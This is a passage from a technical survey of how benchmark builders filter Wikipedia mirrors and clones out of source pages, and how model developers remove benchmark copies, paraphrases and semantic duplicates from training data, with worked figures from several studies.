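Drawing all 100 pairs at random from the remaining pages is better if the builder only wants the surviving copy rate. At a true rate of 9.5%, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way instead of 8. The even sample is more useful for deciding where to move the ceiling, since a random one would include only about five pairs from the band just below the ceiling.

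Even if only a small share of pages are copies, a large share of test items can contain one. If each item has seven pages and copies are spread independently, a copy rate of 9.5% would put at least one copy in about 50% of the items (1 − 0.905⁷). The real share is probably lower, because copies tend to cluster on popular topics. The builder can measure it directly by having assessors read every page in a random sample of items.

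## Keeping legitimate sources

A similarity ceiling also removes pages that a benchmark needs, because some pages with real information about the topic resemble the reference text without being wholesale copies of it. If a topic has only two source pages, filtering may leave none that support the answer.

### Why legitimate pages match

Legitimate sources can share text with a Wikipedia article for several reasons, including quotation. A news report about a disputed article might reprint two of its sentences and add interviews that no mirror contains. Wikipedia also quotes other texts. If its article about a court case quotes the ruling, the ruling and every newspaper that quoted the same lines share them with the reference text.

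Two texts can also share wording because both copied a third. Many older Wikipedia articles began as entries from the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose copyright has expired, and other sites reproduce the same entries. Companies and governments write press releases for others to reuse, so a local paper and a Wikipedia editor may both copy the same paragraph.

Dozens of sites may carry the same syndicated agency report. If a Wikipedia article follows the report's wording, all the copies get about the same score and the filter removes them together. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), researchers collected news articles about mpox and dropped every one that contained "associated press", "reuters" or "wired", so that they would label each story by hand only once. This rule also drops an original report that quotes Reuters once. Repeated sentences in news are not always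 copies. Kuntur and colleagues examined the most frequently reused sentences in their agency data and found that journalists had used shared templates to cover closely related events.

Names and dates alone produce some overlap. Liu and colleagues print the source text that their program selected for an article on Dewey & LeBoeuf, a New York law firm that collapsed in 2012. The text is a few hundred words from press and legal accounts. It shares seven consecutive words with the opening of the Wikipedia article, but these are only the names of the two firms that merged, "Dewey Ballantine and LeBoeuf, Lamb, Greene & MacRae". It also contains about half of the opening's distinct words, which is right at WikiSum's ceiling.

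Sometimes the page came first and Wikipedia copied it. In 2006 Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, searched Google for a few sentences from each of about 12,000 biographical articles. He excluded matches where the other site seemed to have copied Wikipedia, as well as properly attributed public-domain text, leaving 142 articles, or about 1.2% (*Wikipedia critic finds evidence of plagiarism*, *Lawrence Journal-World*).

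Brandt's search probably missed cases. The Signpost's *Plagiarism cleanup* (2006), a report in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describes how volunteers checked the responsible editors' other contributions and cleaned around 100 more articles. One contributor had inserted dozens of film biographies, apparently from an offline source that no web search would find. Brandt himself projected a rate of at least 2%. Reagle objects in *Brandt and Wikipedia plagiarism* that the sample size behind the measured rate is unclear, since Brandt started with 16,750 biographies and only 12,095 had a sentence clean enough to search.

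### Who copied whom

A similarity score cannot show which text was copied from the other. Jaccard similarity and both cosines give the same value regardless of the order in which the texts are compared. Containment changes with the order, but that reflects the lengths of the texts. A reference text that appears in full within a longer page has a containment of 1, whether the page's author copied it from Wikipedia or a Wikipedia editor copied it from the page.

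Whether the page copied Wikipedia or Wikipedia copied the page makes no difference to a model's score, but it changes what to remove. If the page is a mirror of Wikipedia, the builder loses nothing by discarding it. If Wikipedia copied the page, the page is the real source and the reference text is a poor example of writing from several sources, so it makes more sense to drop the test item than the page.

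Wikipedia's editors face the same question whenever they suspect a copyright violation. Wikipedia's *Copyright problems/Advice for clerks* recommends first comparing the age of the web page with the article's edit history. Clerks can also look for old captures of the page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, and use WikiBlame and Who Wrote That to help find the edit that introduced a passage.

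If the page's age is still unclear, the clerk looks at how the text entered Wikipedia. A large block that arrived in one edit, without Wikipedia's formatting, usually came from somewhere else. Text that grew over many edits was probably written on Wikipedia, especially if those edits gradually made it more like the other page. The clerk also considers whether the contributor has copied before, and whether the tone changes abruptly from one of their articles to the next. Official and reputable sites are less likely to have copied Wikipedia without credit, although some have.

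In the 2006 cases, Wikipedia editors reviewing Brandt's list cleared several articles because the other sites seemed to have copied from Wikipedia. One article was older than the website it matched. In another case, on the naturalist John Macoun, the other site credited Wikipedia, but Brandt had not seen the credit. According to the server, the page last changed on 27 October 2006, and Google's stored copy from 14 September confirmed that the site had added the credit later. A builder who checked the page on only one of those dates would have reached a different conclusion depending on the date.

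Text from a reputable publisher may still be copied. Wikipedia's essay *Dealing with papers that copy Wikipedia* describes journal papers that lift paragraphs from the encyclopedia and recommends Who Wrote That for dating each passage. If an editor later cites such a paper in the article it copied, the paper looks like the source of the shared text.

Alshomary and colleagues did none of this and presumed that nearly all the copying was from Wikipedia to other sites. As a rough check, applying Brandt's projection of 2% to the 4.2 million articles in the reuse study gives about 84,000 articles with text copied from elsewhere. Even if the crawl sample had included all their sources, these articles would make up only about 8% of the million that matched something. A sample of biographies from 2006 is weak evidence about all articles in 2018, but the presumption looks reasonable as an average.

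It is much less safe to assume that a matching page copied Wikipedia when Wikipedia cites that page. Editors copy from what they have read and often cite it, so originals should be far more common among cited pages that match an article than among matches from the web at large. WikiSum's clone filter, as Liu and colleagues describe it, covers only search results, so it keeps the cited originals but also keeps any cited page that copied Wikipedia.

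### False alarms from common words

WikiSum's rule removes a page that contains more than half of the distinct words in any section of the article. For a short section, ordinary English can be enough. Suppose an article has this section:

> The lighthouse stands on a rocky point at the entrance to the harbour. A local company built it of granite in 1887, and a radio beacon replaced it in 1962.

The section has 36 words, 30 of them distinct. Of the distinct words, 13 are function words such as "the", "of" and "until", which any page of a few thousand words will contain. Another seven are everyday words ("point", "local", "company", "built", "use", "took" and "place"). A long page about fishing in another country that contains the 13 function words and any three of these seven would score 16/30, or 0.53, and count as a clone.

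Losing the fishing page does no harm, but the rule also removes the best sources. A long independent history of the lighthouse would probably contain all twenty of those words as well as "lighthouse", "harbour", "1887" and "1962", giving it a score of 24/30, or 0.80. If the rule ignores function words, the fishing page scores at most 7/17, or 0.41, and passes, but the history still fails with 11/17, or 0.65.

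Sections this short are common. In WikiSum, a fifth of the articles' opening sections have 37 words or fewer, and the median is 78. Since the rule takes the highest score over all sections, one short section can cause a page to be removed even if it shares little with the rest of the article. A builder can merge short sections with their neighbours, or test them only with word sequences.

The mpox researchers used a similar one-way measure of word overlap and avoided most such errors with a much higher ceiling of 0.95. In their example, one sentence calls whales cool and another calls them large. The sentences share six words, which is 6/9 of one and 6/10 of the other, so a ceiling of 0.5 would treat both as copies.

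### False alarms from one shared passage

Comparing six-word sequences avoids the problem of common words but is sensitive to quotation. If a 100-word section about a treaty quotes a 25-word clause, the clause accounts for 20 of the section's 95 sequences, just above Search2Wiki's ceiling of 0.2. The filter then removes the treaty and every news report that quotes the clause in full, even if the other 75 words of the section appear nowhere else.

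In shorter sections, a shorter run is enough. The table applies the rule to a 100-word section and to WikiSum opening sections of three typical lengths.

| Section length | Six-word sequences | Shortest shared run that removes a page |
|---|---|---|
| 37 words (20th percentile) | 32 | 12 words |
| 78 words (median) | 73 | 20 words |
| 100 words | 95 | 25 words |
| 166 words (80th percentile) | 161 | 38 words |

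A job title that includes a ministry's name, or the full title of a law, can be about twelve words long, so a legitimate source may share that much text with a Wikipedia article without being a copy. A benchmark builder can reduce wrongful removals by excluding text in quotation marks from the comparison and by removing a page only when both the number and the percentage of shared words reach set minimums. Neither step helps when Wikipedia copied text from a press release without quotation marks.

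### Strict or loose

Lowering the ceiling removes more clones but also more legitimate pages. In this invented example, a search returns 900 legitimate pages and 100 clones, and the builder is choosing between two ceilings on the same measure.

| Ceiling | Clones removed | Legitimate pages removed | Pages left | Clones among the pages left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95 | 45 | 860 | 5 (0.6%) |
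| Loose | 80 | 9 | 911 | 20 (2.2%) |

The strict ceiling removes 15 more clones but also 36 more legitimate pages, or 2.4 legitimate pages for each extra clone. It is the better choice if missing a clone does more than 2.4 times as much harm as losing a legitimate page.

In a benchmark scored by word overlap, a missed clone usually does more harm than a lost legitimate page. Suppose the 1,000 pages belong to 100 topics with ten pages each, and no topic has more than one surviving clone. Then 20 topics contain a clone under the loose ceiling and five under the strict one. If a model averages 34.2 on clean topics, as in the WikiSum experiment, and scores 100 on topics with a clone, its average rises to 47.4 under the loose ceiling and 37.5 under the strict one. Under the strict ceiling, each topic loses an average of less than half a legitimate page out of nine.

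Clones are sometimes rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 pages were clones and the error rates stayed the same, the strict ceiling would remove one or two more clones than the loose one, but also about 40 more legitimate pages, or roughly 26 for each extra clone. A loose ceiling is then the better choice, particularly if someone will read the remaining suspicious pages anyway.

Zhao and colleagues could filter strictly because Search2Wiki starts with up to 75 search results per article. They also left out the pages that Wikipedia cites because the number of cited pages varies greatly between articles. As a result, their filter could not remove a cited original.

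### Topics with few sources

Filtering out a page does the most harm to topics with few sources, and averages can obscure this. The median WikiSum article has two citations, and at least a fifth of articles have no more than one. If an editor wrote an article closely from its only cited page, that page is the most likely to exceed the similarity ceiling, even though the reference text depends on it.

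Liu and colleagues found that their model's ROUGE-L F1 fell from 34.2 to 22.6 when they removed the search results, and to 2.8 when they removed the cited pages instead. The second drop probably overstates the value of citations, because a score that low may mean the model failed to learn the task. Even so, the search results did not make up for the missing citations.

Once the filter removes the supporting page, the reference text contains facts that no remaining page states. A model that uses only the source pages omits these facts and loses points, while one that reproduces them from its training data or guesses them correctly gains points. A filter meant to stop one form of contamination can therefore increase the reward for another. After filtering, the builder should measure how much of each reference text the remaining pages support, as AQuaMuSe's recall requirement does. If support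 is too low, the builder can drop the item or cut the unsupported sentences.

These losses mostly affect obscure topics. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 5% of legitimate pages, independently of one another. A topic with one legitimate page then has a 5% chance of losing its only source, while a topic with two has a 0.25% chance of losing both. In practice the second figure would be higher, because pages that reprint the same press release are removed or kept together.

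The overall share of Wikipedia articles removed as duplicates can hide a much larger loss in one language. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) first removed articles with identical text, which took out 1% of documents overall but almost 60% of the 33,819 in Yorùbá. It then discounted articles with a Jaccard similarity above 0.85, which affected 28.33% of all non-English articles, mostly in editions that bots had largely written. Little of value was lost, since many of the Yorùbá pages contained only the word for "reference", and the articles discounted in the second step held just 8.18% of the characters.

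Škorić and Palma's cutoff removed far more of the Serbian articles than of the Bulgarian ones, but their scoring gave some protection to articles with only one match. They averaged three scores and counted missing ones as zero, so an article that resembled only one other could score at most 0.33. This method is suitable for filtering out templated pages, which have many lookalikes, but not for filtering out clones, because one copy is enough to spoil a benchmark item. A benchmark builder can at least report the share of pages removed, broken down by language, subject and number of sources.

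### Cutting out the copied passage

A builder can delete the matching text and keep the rest of the page. This works for a news report that quotes two sentences of Wikipedia, or a travel page that pastes a paragraph of it above its own hotel reviews. It helps little when the page is almost all copied text, like most of the pages in the reuse study.

The program also has to find where the copied passage begins and ends. Alshomary and colleagues tested their alignment program on a standard plagiarism collection, where it scored 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall and penalises splitting one passage into several. It scored 0.84 on undisguised passages. Fragments of rewritten passages would therefore be more likely to remain, and a fragment can still contain the answer.

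Cutting a shared passage is also a mistake when the passage is a quotation or when Wikipedia copied it from the page, because the cut removes the lines that support the reference text. No known experiment compares cutting passages with discarding pages on the same benchmark.

### Blocking known mirrors

Wikipedia's editors keep an alphabetical list of *mirrors and forks*, sites that republish its articles with or without changes. Blocking the listed sites is easy and needs no similarity threshold, but the reuse study suggests that any such list will miss most copies. The roughly 15,000 pages with copied text were spread over 4,898 websites, about three pages per site. The three sites with the most copies had only 646 of the pages, or 4%. Alshomary and colleagues extrapolated that about 600,000 sites on the whole web reuse Wikipedia's text.

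One of those three sites was un.org, the United Nations website, which had 28 pages with reused content. Blocking it would remove a great many original documents to get rid of a few copies. The top site, wikia.com, which hosts fan-written wikis, also has plenty of original material.

The list can be wrong or incomplete about a site. On the Wikipedia talk page *Mirrors and forks/DEF*, the owner of Damn Interesting disputes an entry that called several of the site's articles near-verbatim copies of Wikipedia, and says that Wikipedia copied the site. In a 2019 dispute about the biography site Prabook, on the talk page *Mirrors and forks/PQR*, a commenter argued that Wikipedia had itself taken the shared text from Britannica. The editor who had listed Prabook replied that this was irrelevant, because one copied article was enough for inclusion. That standard makes sense for enforcing a licence,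 but it means that a listed site may be mostly original. For benchmark builders, the list is therefore better for choosing which pages to check than for blocking whole sites.

### Checking dates and attribution

Dates can show that a page did not copy a passage from Wikipedia, but they rarely prove that it did. Wikipedia's edit history shows when the passage was added to the article. If the Wayback Machine captured the same passage on another site before then, that site did not copy it from the article. If the first capture is later, the page may still be older than the Wikipedia passage, because pages can exist for some time before the archive captures them.

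Kuntur and colleagues had better dates than most benchmark builders will have. Each Slovenian Press Agency article had a creation time, and each foreign report had the time the agency received it. Their similarity threshold produced 8,432 matching sentence pairs. They discarded the pairs in which the Slovenian article came first, leaving 4,004, and then kept only the earliest foreign match for each sentence, leaving 1,087.

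The date check removed 53% of the matches, so using similarity alone would have identified many impossible sources. Coincidence would produce a similar share, because when two agencies report an event independently, either may publish first, and about half the pairs will be in the right order by luck. The remaining 4,004 pairs may therefore include many that involved no copying.

If a page credits Wikipedia for its text, the text was copied. But a missing credit is no evidence that a page is original, because most of the copying pages in the reuse study never mention Wikipedia.

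### Sending borderline pages to a judge

People or a language model can check the pages that fall between a loose ceiling and a strict one for clones. In the earlier example, 15 of the 51 pages in that range are clones. A perfect judge would remove only those 15, leaving five clones among 896 pages. That is the same 0.6% share of clones as under the strict ceiling, but it loses nine legitimate pages instead of 45. A judge who is right 90% of the time would leave six or seven clones among about 894 pages, or 0.7%, and lose about 13 legitimate pages.

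Wikipedia's experience suggests that reading the texts is worth the effort. Its editors compare texts with a program called Earwig's Copyvio Detector, but Caeciliusinhorto warns in *Don't rely on Earwig* that it often misses copying and often flags text that is fine. The advice for clerks likewise recommends checking for close paraphrase around the passages it highlights.

Language models offer a cheaper first reading. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) cites a collection of 46,500 artificial pairs of texts on which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, already detected plagiarism well, though its lead over other methods varied by task. The paper's own method asks how much a candidate source helps a language model predict the suspicious text. In simplified form, for a text y and a source x, the gain is

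G(y, x) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

Two independent articles on the same subject help each other a little because they share names and facts, but a copied or paraphrased source should help much more. The method outperformed all others tested on two plagiarism benchmarks, and an experiment on news articles supported its ability to distinguish real sources from texts on the same topic. Nobody appears to have tested it on Wikipedia clones.

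This measure does not show who copied whom either. By Bayes' rule, log P(y | x) − log P(y) equals log P(x | y) − log P(x), so with perfect probabilities the gain is the same in both directions. Real models deviate from this equality, but a judge still needs dates and edit histories to establish who copied whom.

### Reporting scores at several ceilings

A benchmark builder can keep all the pages, publish each one's similarity score, and let users test models at several ceilings. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a multilingual collection of Wikipedia articles and the web pages they cite, takes a similar approach to a different problem, which is that many of the cited pages are error messages or advertisements. It gives each page a predicted quality grade rather than filtering at what it calls an arbitrary threshold. People rated pages and refined the criteria over several rounds, a language model labeled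 more pages, and a smaller program trained on those labels produced the grades.

No known published experiment builds one benchmark at several similarity ceilings and runs the same models on every version. The closest is the RETRO analysis, which changed the overlap limit for the test passages but kept the same database. The effect of a ceiling on a benchmark's rankings is therefore largely unknown.

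The builder could run the models with six-word containment ceilings of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and with no ceiling. All versions should use the same items, limited to those whose reference texts still have enough support at the strictest ceiling. Otherwise, a change in the average could come from a change in the questions. Since a lower ceiling also leaves fewer pages, each version needs a control in which the builder removes the same number of pages at random. If two models change places between ceilings, the builder should not rank one above the other based on a single version.

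## Removing benchmark copies from training data

Even if a benchmark's builder cleans every source page, a model's training data may still contain the answers. Only the model's developer can prevent this, through *decontamination*, which leaves the benchmark unchanged but searches the training crawl for test items and removes whatever matches.

The developer sets a similarity ceiling but no floor, because a page unrelated to any test item is ordinary training text. Wrongly removing a page also does less harm than it does in a benchmark, where losing one page can ruin an item with few sources. A training set has so many documents that losing thousands makes little difference.

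Test items are harder to detect because each is often a single thirty-word question that may appear anywhere in a long page. The developer therefore has to measure how much of the item the page contains. For some benchmarks, removing every copy is impractical. Protecting WikiSum this way would mean deleting 2.3 million Wikipedia articles and all their clones from the training data. Most published work deals instead with exam questions, maths problems and programming tasks.

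### Thirteen words in a row

The early rules relied on a single long match. The GPT-3 paper (2020) treated any 13-gram shared with a test item as contamination, and the GPT-4 report (2023) did the same for any shared 50-character string, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023).

*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a fuller version of the 13-gram method. This version lowercases the benchmark text, standardises the characters, removes stop words and splits the result into 13-grams. It then drops 13-grams that come from exam instructions and other boilerplate. Many benchmarks have a training split that developers may use freely, so it also removes every 13-gram that occurs there. Finally, it searches the training documents for the remaining 13-grams, which occur only in the test split.

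A light edit defeats such a rule. A 40-word problem has 28 13-grams, and changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words alters all of them. Matching shorter sequences causes false alarms. *SRPO* (2026), a paper on training models for long chains of reasoning, reports that a search for runs of eight tokens flagged 3 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. All three shared only stock phrases such as "find the value of x such that".

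### How much of a test item a crawl contains

Counting many short matches is less brittle than looking for one long one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built an index that can find any string in 46 terabytes of web text within seconds, and used it to check 24 benchmarks. They took every 50-character substring of a test item that starts at the beginning of a word. With S as the set of these substrings, the item's score is the share that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

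η = (number of substrings in S that occur at least once) / |S|

An item is "clean" if η is below 20%, "suspicious" from 20% up to 80%, and "dirty" at 80% or more. A question with 30 five-letter words gives 22 substrings. Changing one word in the middle stops nine of them from matching, so η falls from 100% to 59% and a plain copy counts only as suspicious. The search is also case-sensitive. However, the matching substrings need not come from the same page, so stock phrases from several pages could in principle make an item dirty.

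The table gives the percentage of dirty items in DCLM-baseline, a filtered training set drawn from a decade of crawls, and in two Common Crawl collections from early 2025. For large benchmarks, Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 1,000 items.

| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
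| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| MATH-500 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| GSM8K (primary-school maths) | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The 40.1% for SQuAD is less alarming than it looks because, for reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so any crawl that includes Wikipedia or its clones will contain many of them. The figures for MMLU and ARC-Challenge are for the questions themselves. A language model classified 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline as appearing with the correct answer, in the same form as in the benchmark. In the 2025-05 crawl, the share was 58%, and another 30.2% appeared with no answer.

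These rates describe the collections before developers remove any matches. A developer who removed the matches before training would expose the model to fewer test items.

### Scoring matches and removing documents

*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models, documents a recent version of this step in detail. The K2 team adapted a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which works as follows:

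1. It splits each test item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a passage. A document that copies only the question then scores lower than one that copies everything.
2. It builds an index of all the 8-token sequences in the test items and looks for them in every training document.
3. When it finds one, it extends the match token by token in both texts.
4. It scores the overlap, giving more weight to rare sequences than to common ones. Short items have to match more closely than long ones.
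5. It removes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

The weighting addresses the problem in the SRPO check because a phrase that opens hundreds of maths problems adds much less to the score than an unusual name or number.

The team scanned its data for 208 benchmarks and removed the matches for the 18 on which it reports results. It found 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents across the datasets for which it gives full counts. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 84.6% of the matches, while GPQA's hardest subset had none. The worst dataset had matches in only 0.026% of its documents, and almost all the others were at or below 0.01%. These low rates are consistent with the much higher rates in the previous table, because a single page among millions is enough to make a test item dirty.

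About 172,000 of the removed matches, or 87%, scored at least 0.95, so most were near-exact copies. This is weak evidence of how people copy test questions, because a search for shared wording can hardly find other kinds of copies. According to the report, the method misses paraphrased and translated items.

Translation can hide benchmark copies in multilingual training data. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a training set that a model translated from English into 36 languages. A copied English test question no longer matches the original once it is in Finnish, so for their training experiment the researchers decontaminated the English documents before translating them. They did not do this for the dataset they released.

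### Letting a model judge the close cases

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure that also catches reworded copies. NVIDIA applied it to post-training data, the worked examples and graded tasks that a model sees after its general training on web text. A program compares each sample with every question from 30 benchmarks and calculates two scores. The verbatim score is the share of the question's 8-word and 13-word sequences that also appear in the sample. For the semantic score, the program cuts both texts into overlapping 512-byte windows, compares the embeddings of each window in the sample with those in the question, and takes the highest cosine similarity.

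Claude Opus 4.6 judges each pair that is among the closest matches for its question and has a verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 or a semantic overlap of at least 0.75. It gives the pair one of six labels. Four count as contamination: a direct copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer and a leaked method. The other two cover texts that share only a topic or style, or nothing. The model also rates, from 0 to 4, how unfair an advantage the sample would give. The program removes samples that have a contamination label and a rating of 3 or 4.

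A pair above the 0.5 and 0.75 thresholds may therefore well stay in the data, so the thresholds are not ceilings. Only about 3% of the pairs that reached the judge counted as severe contamination, so removing everything above the two thresholds would have discarded mostly legitimate samples. The procedure removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. These matched 6% of the benchmark questions, including a quarter of MATH-500. Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese, and a few of those asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.

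To estimate how much the procedure misses, NVIDIA altered the questions of two benchmarks in 13 ways, from random typing errors to paraphrase and translation, and mixed them with questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 caught 26.3% of the altered tasks. Semantic overlap caught 61.2% with a stricter threshold of 0.85, which NVIDIA needed to avoid false alarms, and the judge caught 87.5%. On GPQA, semantic overlap caught 47.4% and the judge 79.1%. The judge wrongly flagged one of 12,763 unrelated questions.

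A judge thus allows a looser threshold, because it can reject false matches. But it checks only the pairs flagged by scores that take less compute, and the program keeps everything else. For example, about one in five translated GPQA questions escaped all three methods.

In a specialised field, most matches found by embeddings can be false alarms. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) checked several public post-training datasets against four security benchmarks in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*, which describes Cisco's language model for cybersecurity. In the Tülu 3 dataset, embeddings found a match for 28% of the 500 questions in CyberMetric, but a language model confirmed matches for only 0.6%. For the Alpaca dataset, the figures were 33.2% and 2.2%. Exact and n-gram matching found nothing in either dataset. Security texts share a vocabulary,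 and the embedding model had probably seen too few of them to tell one topic from another.

To limit such errors, Weerawardhena and colleagues raised their similarity threshold to about 0.75 to 0.8 and had a language model check a subset of the matches. AQuaMuSe uses a similar value, 0.8, as the minimum for keeping a source page, whereas a training item above Weerawardhena and colleagues' threshold is a candidate for removal.

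One dataset was built from a benchmark's own tasks, so it served as a check on the methods. On one of the benchmark's three parts, exact matching flagged 83.1% of the items and embeddings flagged 91.5%, but the language model confirmed only 74.9%. The language model should therefore be used to add to the exact matches, not to reject any of them.

### The same task in other words

All these methods start from some resemblance between two texts. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that do not closely resemble a test item, but where learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. They call such items *semantic duplicates* and training on them *soft contamination*.

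A training item can share a benchmark task's algorithm without being a near-duplicate of it. For example, a task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A training item asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, a program written for the training item also solves the MBPP task. The two items were different problems with the same algorithm in 43% of the MBPP pairs that the researchers classified and 63% of those from Codeforces, a benchmark of competition programming.

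Researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, which is all public. They covered a 1% sample of the general training text and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes. For each test item, they took matches from the top 0.1% by embedding similarity and had a language model judge whether up to 100 matches from each of five datasets were semantic duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems.

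The MBPP result is solid because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. The Codeforces figure is less certain. The judge missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem, which would make the figure too low. But it also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs, which would make the figure too high. With hundreds of candidates per problem, even a small error rate can produce at least one false match for many problems. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed some of these false matches.

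The researchers then applied several published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs. The table shows the percentage that each would have removed.

| Method | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as for GPT-4 | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| 13-gram overlap, as for GPT-3 | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| Full procedure for Olmo 3 | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Full procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| MinHash at 0.8 with 13-gram containment | 0.09 | 0.00 |
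| All methods tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

No single method removed more than 6.5%. This is partly because Olmo 3's developers had already run a standard decontamination, and pairs that survive one word-based filter will mostly survive another. The test also did not include a procedure like NVIDIA's, which uses a judge that has a label for leaked methods. However, many semantic duplicates might never reach that judge. In the Olmo 3 data, the share of duplicates rose most steeply between similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, below NVIDIA's cutoff of 0.75, although the two teams used different embedding models and their scores are not directly comparable.

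A trained filter is one possible remedy. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to recognise MBPP duplicates, and on a test set in which a quarter of the pairs were duplicates, 97.7% of the pairs it flagged were duplicates. Duplicates are much rarer in real training data, where the researchers estimate that about 4 in 10,000 examples duplicate any given MBPP item. At the error rates in their test, for every 10,000 examples the filter would find between three and four duplicates and wrongly flag about 71 other examples. It would therefore need a shortlist of likely duplicates to check, as NVIDIA's judge does.

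The search also found that at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in ZebraLogic's test set appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises on graded tasks. Olmo 3's developers report results on this benchmark and have since corrected the error. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, which the researchers attribute to the copied puzzles. The evidence for this is thin, since the score had risen by more than ten points in the previous stage, where they found no copies.

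### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure how much duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the "seen" items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. The exact duplicates were the test items themselves, while the semantic duplicates were newly generated. For MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from a plan of clues, they wrote new stories from the same or slightly altered plans. For ZebraLogic, they reworded puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, for example replacing colours with shapes. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and wrote different solutions. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, supplied the reasoning for the mysteries and puzzles.

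Another group of models was trained on the non-duplicate items from Olmo 3's own data that had the most similar embeddings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Fine-tuned on | MuSR seen | MuSR unseen | ZebraLogic seen | ZebraLogic unseen | MBPP seen | MBPP unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 66.0 | – | 36.9 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
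| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar text, no duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 22.9 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, every kind of duplicate added about 20 points, with equal gains on the seen and unseen halves. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped but semantic duplicates did not. On MBPP, exact copies helped mostly on the seen items, while semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen items and 7.2 on the unseen ones. The 7.2-point gain could be chance, as each figure has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

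Similar text that contained no duplicates produced no clear gain on any of the benchmarks. The researchers conclude that duplication matters and a shared topic does not. This comparison is weak for MuSR because nothing in the searched data came close to a MuSR mystery, with the highest similarity around 0.4. The researchers did not report training on new mysteries of the same kind with different plots. If those had also added 20 points, the cause would be practice with the format and a good teacher's reasoning rather than duplication. The teacher did affect the result, since the MuSR score after three rounds of training was about four points lower with reasoning from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini.

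The paper calls a gain *shallow generalization* if it extends to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Each benchmark therefore had a control benchmark. MuSR's was True Detective, another set of mysteries, where the score stayed between 27.7% and 29.8%. But Olmo 3 had started at 28.3%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing, so the control may have been too hard for the model to show any improvement. ZebraLogic's control consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. MBPP's control was HumanEval, another programming test, where the semantic duplicates raised the score from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the MBPP gain, at least, was not shallow.

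Another problem with ZebraLogic is that Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of its puzzles, so many "unseen" items were not new to the model.

### A more realistic dose

Training only on duplicates is an extreme case, so Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary post-training examples with duplicates of MuSR items. Each of the 125 seen items had four duplicates, which matches the estimated rate of 4 in 10,000. They trained one model on this mixture, one on a version with exact copies, and one on a clean version. After ten passes through the data, the models scored as follows.

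| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. The two Qwen models also learned the exact copies almost perfectly. These effects are far larger than those in the leaked-query study described earlier.

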